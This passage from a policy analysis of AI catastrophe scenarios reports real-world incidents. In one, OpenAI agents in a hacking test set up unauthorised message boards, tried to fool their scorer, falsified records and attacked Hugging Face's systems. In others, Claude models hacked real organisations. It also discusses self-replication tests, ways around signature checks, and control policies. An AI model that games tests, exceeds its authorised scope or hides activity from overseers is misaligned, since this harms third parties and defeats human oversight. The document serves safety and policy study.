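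OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

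Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the secret data without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the data and fail them. Hundreds then looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, and about 700 joined an attack that gave them access to parts of the company's internal systems.

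As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. The attack was therefore purposeful but based on a mistake. Individual agents were also often unreliable. They set off false alarms, made confident but wrong predictions, and sometimes crashed their own runs. The group still made progress because other agents could reuse whatever worked.

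This is better evidence for the intelligence account than any single model's test score, because it involved planning over several days towards an aim that OpenAI didn't want. The *Hot Mess* results don't cover this kind of case, because they came from tasks with a well-chosen target, whereas the agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score by means that defeated the purpose of the test.

### What did the agents want?

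METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. Most had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
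| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. They were made by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they were misleading. Even if a fair number were wrong, the scorer would still be a very common reason.

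The agents' interest in infrastructure and login details fits instrumental convergence, since these were useful for many different tasks. The agents showed less sign of a drive to survive. Some risked ending or failing their own runs to get information for the others. One agent, running low on its budget, passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, because a copy with the same goal can carry on after the original stops. But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look, since many volunteers had concluded that they could no longer pass. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

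Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and it never tried to in any of them. The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer and get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to avoid detection by people.

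The incident shows that a goal as minor as passing a test can lead capable agents to attack a company unconnected to the test, though their actions don't amount to a plan to take power from humanity. METR didn't investigate how training produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse, so the incident is weak evidence of how far they would have gone.

### Were the models playing a part?

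Much of the earlier evidence of deceptive AI comes from staged tests, in which researchers write a story and give the model a role. A common objection is that a language model learns by predicting text, so it may just be continuing the story the way such stories usually go. Boudry argues more generally that training can give a model only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes its love gives only the appearance of romantic feelings. In his view, real deception serves the deceiver's interests, and nothing about a model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone.

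Boudry accepts that the appearance can be worrying enough. A threat model, however, depends on whether the behaviour would continue when the consequences were real. An AI model that was only role-playing might stop once it received evidence that the victims were real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did in that position. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment.

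Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but this didn't make it stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, it had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

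The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and it stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. Role-play explains well how these attacks began, since Anthropic had asked the models to act as hackers in an imaginary setting, but it explains less fully why Opus 4.7 continued. The incidents also show that role-play can do real damage if a model mistakes a real setting for an imaginary one.

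The newest model behaved best, which is some evidence against the idea that greater capability makes models more dangerous. But Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents. It also has an interest in the comparison, because it argues that its own incidents, unlike OpenAI's, were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Role-play explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Agents told to hack something may still have slipped into the role of a hacking gang, and their excitement at finding one another does read a little like fiction. If so, they followed the role despite what they had written about the limits of their task.

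On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, detected unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. That is about 8% of runs, while Anthropic's six cases are about one in 23,500. The two rates can't be compared directly, because AISI's comes from a single challenge that went wrong and Anthropic's from everything it reviewed. But they suggest the chance of such behaviour depends heavily on the task and setting.

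### Means and persistence

The agents in these incidents had no bodies and did their damage by hacking, which shows that software can do serious harm without robots. The harm was to data and computer systems, so the incidents don't show that software could cause mass death. METR thinks the group of agents in the Hugging Face incident achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. This supports Karnofsky's argument that many copies of a capable system could be dangerous even if none was superintelligent.

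Persistence was the weakest part of the threat. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and their budgets limited how long they could work. A large share stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI had also launched the agents itself, so they weren't the descendants of earlier agents that had survived and multiplied. But their methods did spread. Agents copied and improved one another's techniques, and later agents took up some of what earlier ones had left behind. Some techniques spread more widely than others. At least three agents found ways to falsify parts of their own records before another agent's method caught on, possibly because that agent had posted code that was easy to reuse.

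This resembles the way ideas spread in a human culture. The methods varied, and agents passed them on at different rates, so Lewontin's conditions may hold for the methods. But the agents were more like breeders than a blind environment, because they already had the goal of passing the test and spread the methods that seemed useful for it.

Natural selection is also a poor explanation for what happened in the days before the attack. Earlier agents had left one another messages in the same internal system. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced that system with a fresh copy, wiping the messages. Two days later, new agents were communicating again, without needing to inherit the practice from any surviving agent. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If a tendency comes from training, it returns whenever somebody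 starts the model again, so deleting individual agents doesn't remove it.

### Can models copy themselves?

Agents that could start copies of themselves on other people's computers would be much harder to stop. According to Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

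AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks as simplified self-replication. AISI's self-replication benchmark, RepliBench, tests the component skills separately, often with simulated versions of services such as cloud providers and payment processors. AISI explains that a model probably needs to be able to do all of these tasks to replicate by itself, but might still fail to put them together.

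A model can usually succeed at each step of copying itself and still usually fail at the whole task. Suppose copying takes four steps, such as getting money, taking the model's files, installing them on a new computer and keeping them running. If a model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). For the number of copies to grow, each copy must produce more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it. At 13%, each copy would need at least eight attempts. If the success rate at each step rose to 80%, three attempts would be enough.

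These figures are invented, but they show how a moderate improvement in skill could turn a population that dies out into one that grows. Removing copies quickly would also help, because a copy with time for only two attempts would fail to replace itself even at the higher rate.

AISI's benchmark results are also getting old, since its RepliBench scores date from the third quarter of 2025, before the models in the July 2026 incidents came out. The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite go further, but they also took place under test conditions, so they don't settle how close AI is to open evolution.

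### What do experts expect?

Most surveys ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, which reveals little about what they think would cause it. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked about causes in their 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied.

They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of several explanations. In one, a single superintelligent system with the wrong goals took control. In another, many systems that sought influence gradually gained it. In a third, society chased targets that were easy to measure until it lost control of its future. The other options were war, deliberate misuse and any other cause.

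No scenario was a clear favourite. Respondents disagreed widely, and most had little confidence in their own estimates. The survey is useful evidence that people who worried about AI in 2021 didn't all have the same catastrophe in mind, but it is weak evidence about which scenario is most likely, because the respondents had chosen to work on these risks. It also had no separate scenario for robots or for programs that evolve, so we can't tell how respondents would have ranked those.

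A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 15% of those contacted responded. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

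A different group of respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so the numbers partly reflect the wording. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. The most widespread worry was that AI would make it easy to spread false information, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large majorities said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and about authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. These scenarios don't require a machine to have goals of its own, because people supply the motive. But the ratings may not match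 how severe respondents thought each harm would be, since someone could be more concerned about a likely harm than about a worse one that seemed remote.

Severin Field's smaller 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the arguments themselves. Their answers fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least worried about AI tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to look them up.

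## What control measures and policies follow from each account?

Experts who see AI as a tool that people can control will want different laws from those who see it as an agent that might escape control. Someone who expects a machine to outwit its overseers wants developers to stop before they build it. Stopping them doesn't help much against armed drones, which can kill without being clever, or against a program that spreads because nobody controls who copies it. Each account makes a different assumption about where people can still exercise control, and governments have acted on some of these assumptions much more than on others.

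### Acting before a machine can outwit people

On the intelligence account, people can't rely on correcting a very capable machine later, because it may predict what they will check. Regulators therefore need a warning sign that lets them act before anyone builds one. Most laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
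|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 15 days |
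| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |

These laws all allow developers to cross their thresholds, but those that do must test their models, explain how they manage the risks and report what goes wrong. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it covers include a model evading its developer's control.

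Some companies also set thresholds based on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking ability in February 2026, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first at the Critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The threshold led to tighter controls but did not halt the release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

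A company that sets its own thresholds also runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results. It can later change its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, faster than most legislatures can pass a law. The July attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late.

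### Why training compute is an imperfect proxy

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and falls under the stricter rules. The two models might be almost equally capable.

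The same amount of compute also yields more capability every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 27 months, and a fixed threshold would miss it soon afterwards. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities at much lower cost.

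How dangerous a system is depends only partly on its training. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it spends more compute working on it, and an operator can run many copies at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A threshold for training one model doesn't limit how many copies anyone runs.

Compute still has an important advantage if the intelligence account is right, because a capable model might hide its abilities in a test but can't change the number of operations used to train it. Developers also know roughly what that number will be before training starts. Compute works best as a quick first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. The AI Act partly treats it this way, since the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

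### Calls to stop or slow down

If a model might outwit its overseers, testing it once it is finished may not be enough. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

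The statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the ban. Regulators would have to recognise a project heading for superintelligence before it got there, and a company could always say that its next model would be only slightly better than the last. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much stricter rule, with international monitoring of anyone who has more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. At realistic speeds, eight such chips would need about a century to perform 10^25 operations. The limit is so low because methods keep improving. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in less than four and a half years.

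Such a rule would place a heavy burden on universities, hospitals and small companies that use clusters of that size for work unrelated to superintelligence, and inspectors would need access to many buildings. The rule makes sense if one thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. If the risk is about 5%, as Carlsmith originally estimated, it is much harder to say whether the rule would be justified, since a less drastic measure might remove a good part of that risk.

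Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate globally. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. This step is the easiest to take alone because a company gives up little of its lead. Coordinating the pace faces a legal obstacle as well as a commercial one, because competition authorities could treat an agreement between rivals to delay their products as a cartel.

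Evaluators can only report what they see, so information from employees matters too. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public without being punished. California's law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Such protections help when people inside a company can see the danger, but on the intelligence account, the worst case is a danger that they fail to detect.

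### Controlling weapons

People who worry mainly about bodies assume that machines are easiest to control at the point where they touch the physical world. A state can guard a weapons store, inspect a factory or refuse to sell a part, however clever the software is. The most important negotiations of this kind concern autonomous weapons, which, according to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

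This definition fits the embodiment account well because it doesn't depend on intelligence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and that a remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous if a person decides to strike. The laws of war already apply to all these weapons, so armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules.

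They have discussed this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the draft text the group discussed would require "context appropriate human judgment and control".

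The treaty's members then held a review conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes.

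Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any one of the 128 members can block a decision. But in October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports.

According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, some observers and former military officers suggest that states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country has a veto. Governments did this in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and ThePrint notes that some European countries have recently withdrawn because of Russian threats. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore bind mainly the countries least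 likely to build huge swarms of them, but it could still make such weapons less respectable and harder to buy.

The practical meaning of "human judgment and control" matters as much as whether the rules are binding. Suppose an officer wants to send 100,000 drones against a city, and a person has to spend ten seconds approving each strike. One operator working without a break would need more than 11 days, so the officer would need many operators, some of whom might refuse. If a single approval can cover the whole swarm, the rule doesn't slow the attack.

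The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. This would address the massacre scenario more directly than a general requirement for human control. But inspectors would find it hard to verify either rule, because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Counting drones is easier, though few armies would accept a limit on machines they also use for reconnaissance. A treaty would hinder an officer staging a coup only by reducing the number of suitable weapons he can find, since he is already breaking the law.

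### Robots and laboratories

Civilian robots come under ordinary product law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, covers hazards ranging from unsafe materials to people getting trapped inside a machine, and it requires ways to stop a machine in an emergency. It also mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and different levels of autonomy. A robot must not act outside its defined task and area of movement. Manufacturers must show that their machines meet the requirements before they sell them.

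Perlo and colleagues compared rules like these in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found several gaps, starting with certification. Regulators can assume that a car will stay on roads, but a general-purpose robot might go into homes, shops and schools. Laboratories that test locks and materials aren't equipped to judge how such a robot will behave, and nobody has settled which regulator would be responsible. Researchers also have few good tests of how safely AI-controlled robots act, although they have many for chatbots.

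The rules are also unclear about what must happen after a machine is sold. The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine "at all times", but Perlo and colleagues ask whether that means steering it as it moves, sending it a new model or something else, and who would do it. They also describe a conflict over records. Data about a machine's safety decisions must be kept for a year under the Machinery Regulation, but high-risk AI systems must keep their records for at least six months under the AI Act. A company could satisfy both by keeping everything for a year, so this conflict matters less than the delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*.

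Drone rules can depend heavily on trust in the people who fly them. The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for each flight, even if the drone navigates by itself. But Perlo and colleagues found that national authorities often accept pilots' own declarations that their flights put few people nearby at risk. American rules require drones to broadcast their identity and location, which helps the police find a careless owner, but someone planning an attack could switch the broadcast off.

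These rules are mostly for preventing accidents to one person at a time, and they cover scenarios that could grow into a catastrophe much less thoroughly. Perlo and colleagues found a significant lack of rules on the concentration of power for ordinary robots, self-driving vehicles and virtual agents. They also ask whether a robot should be allowed to build other robots, and note that policies have barely addressed such questions. This question may be the most important one for the embodiment account, since a limit on robots building robots would keep machines dependent on human labour. Weapons are another gap, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons.

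Another point of control is the sale of synthetic DNA. To make a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence, a machine or its helper would normally order pieces of DNA from a company that synthesises them. Many of these companies check whether an order matches a known pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A 2024 American framework asked organisations that receive federal research money to buy only from suppliers that make these checks, and a May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework. A rule tied to research funding doesn't cover a private buyer who uses a company that doesn't screen.

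A more intelligent customer could also get past the checks. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that they had different sequences but might still work. Some screening programs missed many of them. After the researchers and the software's suppliers improved the programs, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A customer could also divide an order among several companies so that none saw a complete sequence. To prevent that, the companies would have to share information about orders, which they are often reluctant to do because their customers' research is confidential.

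The main weakness of physical controls is that there are many places to defend. Closing one route to a laboratory doesn't protect the power grid, and a machine that plans well would look for whichever route people had neglected. But these controls have the advantage that they also work against people. A DNA company can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether a terrorist, a careless student or an AI system placed it.

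### Controlling which systems copy themselves

If the danger comes from natural selection among machines, control depends on who decides which systems reproduce and on what makes them successful. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side's summary of a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, lists the safeguards they propose for each part of this process. A system would need a person's approval to deploy itself or set itself up on a new computer. Reviewers would check where changes to a model came from, including adapters (small files of extra parameters that alter a model's behaviour) and merges of several models. Routine testing would put deceptive versions at a disadvantage, making them less likely to spread. The list also includes licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

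In their abstract, Müller and colleagues describe part of this as treating model variants like genetic material. Suppose people make 20 modified versions of a model, then 20 versions of each of those, then 20 versions of each of the newest ones. The original now has 8,420 descendants. If someone finds a hidden fault in the original, a complete family tree would show which systems might have inherited it. Without one, investigators would have to test every model they could find.

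Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in law until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. They say current frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and intended use, which may not reveal when a single system is turning into an evolving population. The table applies their five-part assessment to three cases, using earlier accounts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the July attack.

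| Property | Ordinary chatbot | Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts new copies | No, the company does | Yes, inside the experiment | No, OpenAI launched them |
| Changes persist and pass on | Little between users | Yes, in an archive of agents | Yes, through shared messages and files |
| Source of variation | Engineers | A language model rewrites the code | Agents improve one another's methods |
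| What selects | Company tests and customers | Scores on programming tests | Whatever helps to pass the test |
| Reach into the outside world | Depends on its tools | Confined to a test environment | The internet and another company's systems |

None of these cases has all five properties to a dangerous degree, and comparing them shows which missing property each system should be kept from gaining. This would mean preventing the July agents from renting servers and starting copies of themselves, and keeping the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment closed.

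Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep a record of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memory, tools and adapters. They would also forbid the release of any system that could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. To be released, a system would have to run in a restricted environment, with an independent log of its riskiest actions, and pass shutdown tests, fixed in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in conditions unlike those it trained in.

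Another condition is that each version must be signed and revocable. To create a digital signature, the developer could run an approved version through a function that turns the whole file into a short number, then encode that number with a secret key. A computer that receives the file recalculates the number and uses a public key to check that it matches the signature. If anyone has changed even one parameter, the numbers differ and the computer refuses to run the file. The developer can later withdraw approval by adding the version to a list of revoked signatures.

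This would be a strong control, but only on computers that check signatures. An escaped program would do best on other computers, and imperfect control of this kind selects for programs that get round it. Identity checks by cloud companies could close part of the gap. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A similar rule for all customers would make it harder for an agent to rent a server under a false name, although the agent might still hack one or pay a person to rent one.

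Rana and Singh's proposal is also less measurable than they intend. They list prohibitions but give no data on how much copying, variation or persistence would be dangerous, and they don't define a high-impact system. Tying the conditions to release has the same drawback as other release thresholds. Still, a ban on obtaining servers without permission is much easier to check than a general requirement that a system be safe.

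No law in the EU, California or New York specifically bans AI systems from copying themselves. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as a systemic risk, and laws against computer misuse apply to people who release worms. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among those who signed. Boudry also supports a ban, which makes it the least disputed policy in the debate about machine evolution.

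A ban would need careful wording because ordinary software routinely copies itself, as when a website starts extra copies of a program to handle more visitors. The dangerous case is a system that starts running, without being told to, somewhere its operator hasn't approved. Researchers would need an exemption to test whether models can do this, but such tests can go wrong, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

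### Agreements to reduce racing

None of these safeguards would remove the pressure on companies and states to hand decisions to machines or skimp on safety. Under this form of the selection account, controlling the risk means changing what competitors gain by holding back, which usually requires an agreement.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The accord might make companies' conduct easier to check, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI or how many decisions their customers delegate to AI.

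The United States and China reached a separate agreement that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". This wording doesn't commit either side to a view about superintelligence.

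Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the aims on 10 November, before a meeting of the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings. He also said they would keep competing.

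Whether talking can slow a race depends on what each side wants. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back and 6 if both race. A country that races alone gets 8, and one that holds back alone gets 3. (The figures are invented.) Each would rather hold back if the other does, but neither wants to be the only one. If a country thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back, it does better by holding back when

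10p + 3(1 − p) > 8p + 6(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 60%. Inspections or shared test results that raised p from 50% to 70% would be enough to change its decision, even without any penalty for cheating.

If racing alone is worth 15 instead of 8, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no value of p is high enough to justify restraint. Only a penalty or a reward can change that. The companies choosing whether to keep human review of their AI were in this position until the regulator introduced a fine. Dialogue or a voluntary accord can therefore end a race driven by fear of falling behind, but not one driven by the prize for winning.

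It isn't clear which kind of race the two countries are in. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the warning channel, he said he was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve America's lead. That sounds closer to the second kind. If so, the channel could still stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would do little to slow development.

### Would many open models be safer than a few controlled ones?

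The hardest conflict between these policies is over open models, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and change. If the main danger is one system becoming far more capable than the rest, having many capable systems under different owners might help. They could detect an attack, repair the weaknesses it exploited and resist anyone who tried to take control. But every published model also gives natural selection more variants to act on, and nobody can recall the copies.

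Whether one developer or many is safer depends on how reliably developers can contain each other's systems. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2% chance of producing a system that tries to take control. With only one developer, and nobody else able to stop its system, the risk is 2%. With 50 independent developers, the chance that at least one produces such a system is 64%, but the others may be able to contain it. The total risk is then about 1% if containment fails for 1% of such systems, and about 5% if it fails for 5%. Having many developers is safer than having one only if containment fails less than about 2% of the time.

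The argument for diversity therefore depends on defenders stopping nearly every dangerous system and on developers failing independently. But developers borrow one another's methods, and many users modify the same few open models, so systems that should check each other may share the same fault. None of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a person. They all came from one company, so this is weak evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave, but it shows that running many agents doesn't guarantee that some will guard against the others.

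Open models also make several proposed safeguards much harder to use. A developer can't revoke a signature on a computer that never checks it, and can't keep a record of changes that strangers make in private. An escaped program needs only one suitable version, though Boudry may be right that varied selectors make the average model less likely to turn selfish.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that central human control of AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete". This would solve the problem of copying, but it would require an extremely powerful institution that knew what was running on most of the world's computers and could stop any of it. A government or company that controlled this institution could use the best systems itself and deny them to its opponents. On the intelligence account, a machine would also have only one organisation to outwit.

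Müller and colleagues argue that, when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This principle doesn't settle the choice between open models and central control, because each has its own worst outcome. For open models, it is a replicator that nobody can remove, and for central control, it is a permanent dictatorship or a machine that has captured the only institution able to stop it. To choose between them, governments need at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is, although the principle was supposed to let them decide without one.

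Some policies fall between the two extremes. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and publish the parameters later if the model passes stricter tests. Those tests would have to include versions retrained to remove the safeguards. The AI Act already takes a small step in this direction by exempting open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. A ban on self-replicating agents is also compatible with open models, because people could be allowed to download a model but not to let it spread by itself. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on publication, but it would restrict far fewer harmless uses.

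### Policies that miss or undo one another

A policy based on one account can fail to address the danger described by another. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American ones. If a program built on such a model learned to copy itself and avoid deletion, compute thresholds wouldn't cover it. They wouldn't cover a simple worm either, because it uses no training compute. Rules for robots and autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to the program, the worm or the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because none of them involves a machine that moves or fires anything.

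A government could ban self-copying software and still buy 100,000 drones that follow simple rules. Those drones would come from a factory, and their software might need very little compute. Laws based on how machines perform in reasoning tests would not cover them either.

Some policies also interfere with one another over time. Slowing AI development gives researchers longer to make it safe, but if robots continue to spread in the meantime, a dangerous system that arrives later could take over more of them, and machines would be closer to self-sufficiency. A pause on AI that did not cover robot factories might therefore make a system less likely to attempt harm but more able to cause it. Limiting the number of robots that could work without people would preserve the pause's benefit, but it would also delay help for ageing populations and workers in dangerous trades, and companies could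 expect foreign rivals to keep building such robots.

The accounts also conflict over obedience. People who fear superintelligence or uncontrolled evolution want machines to accept correction and let people switch them off. People who fear armed robots have a reason to want some machines to refuse orders. Soldiers can sometimes stop a massacre by refusing to take part, and a drone that always obeys its commander removes that safeguard.

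A machine that accepts every order to stop but sometimes refuses an order to attack would partly satisfy both. Engineers could build separate systems for the two kinds of order, so that any one of several people could halt a weapon but all of them would have to approve an attack. This would make a coup harder without giving the machine a reason to resist shutdown. However, the weapon would be slower to attack, and an enemy could disable it more easily by imitating just one of the people able to stop it. An army that expected to fight a less cautious opponent would be tempted to remove the protection.
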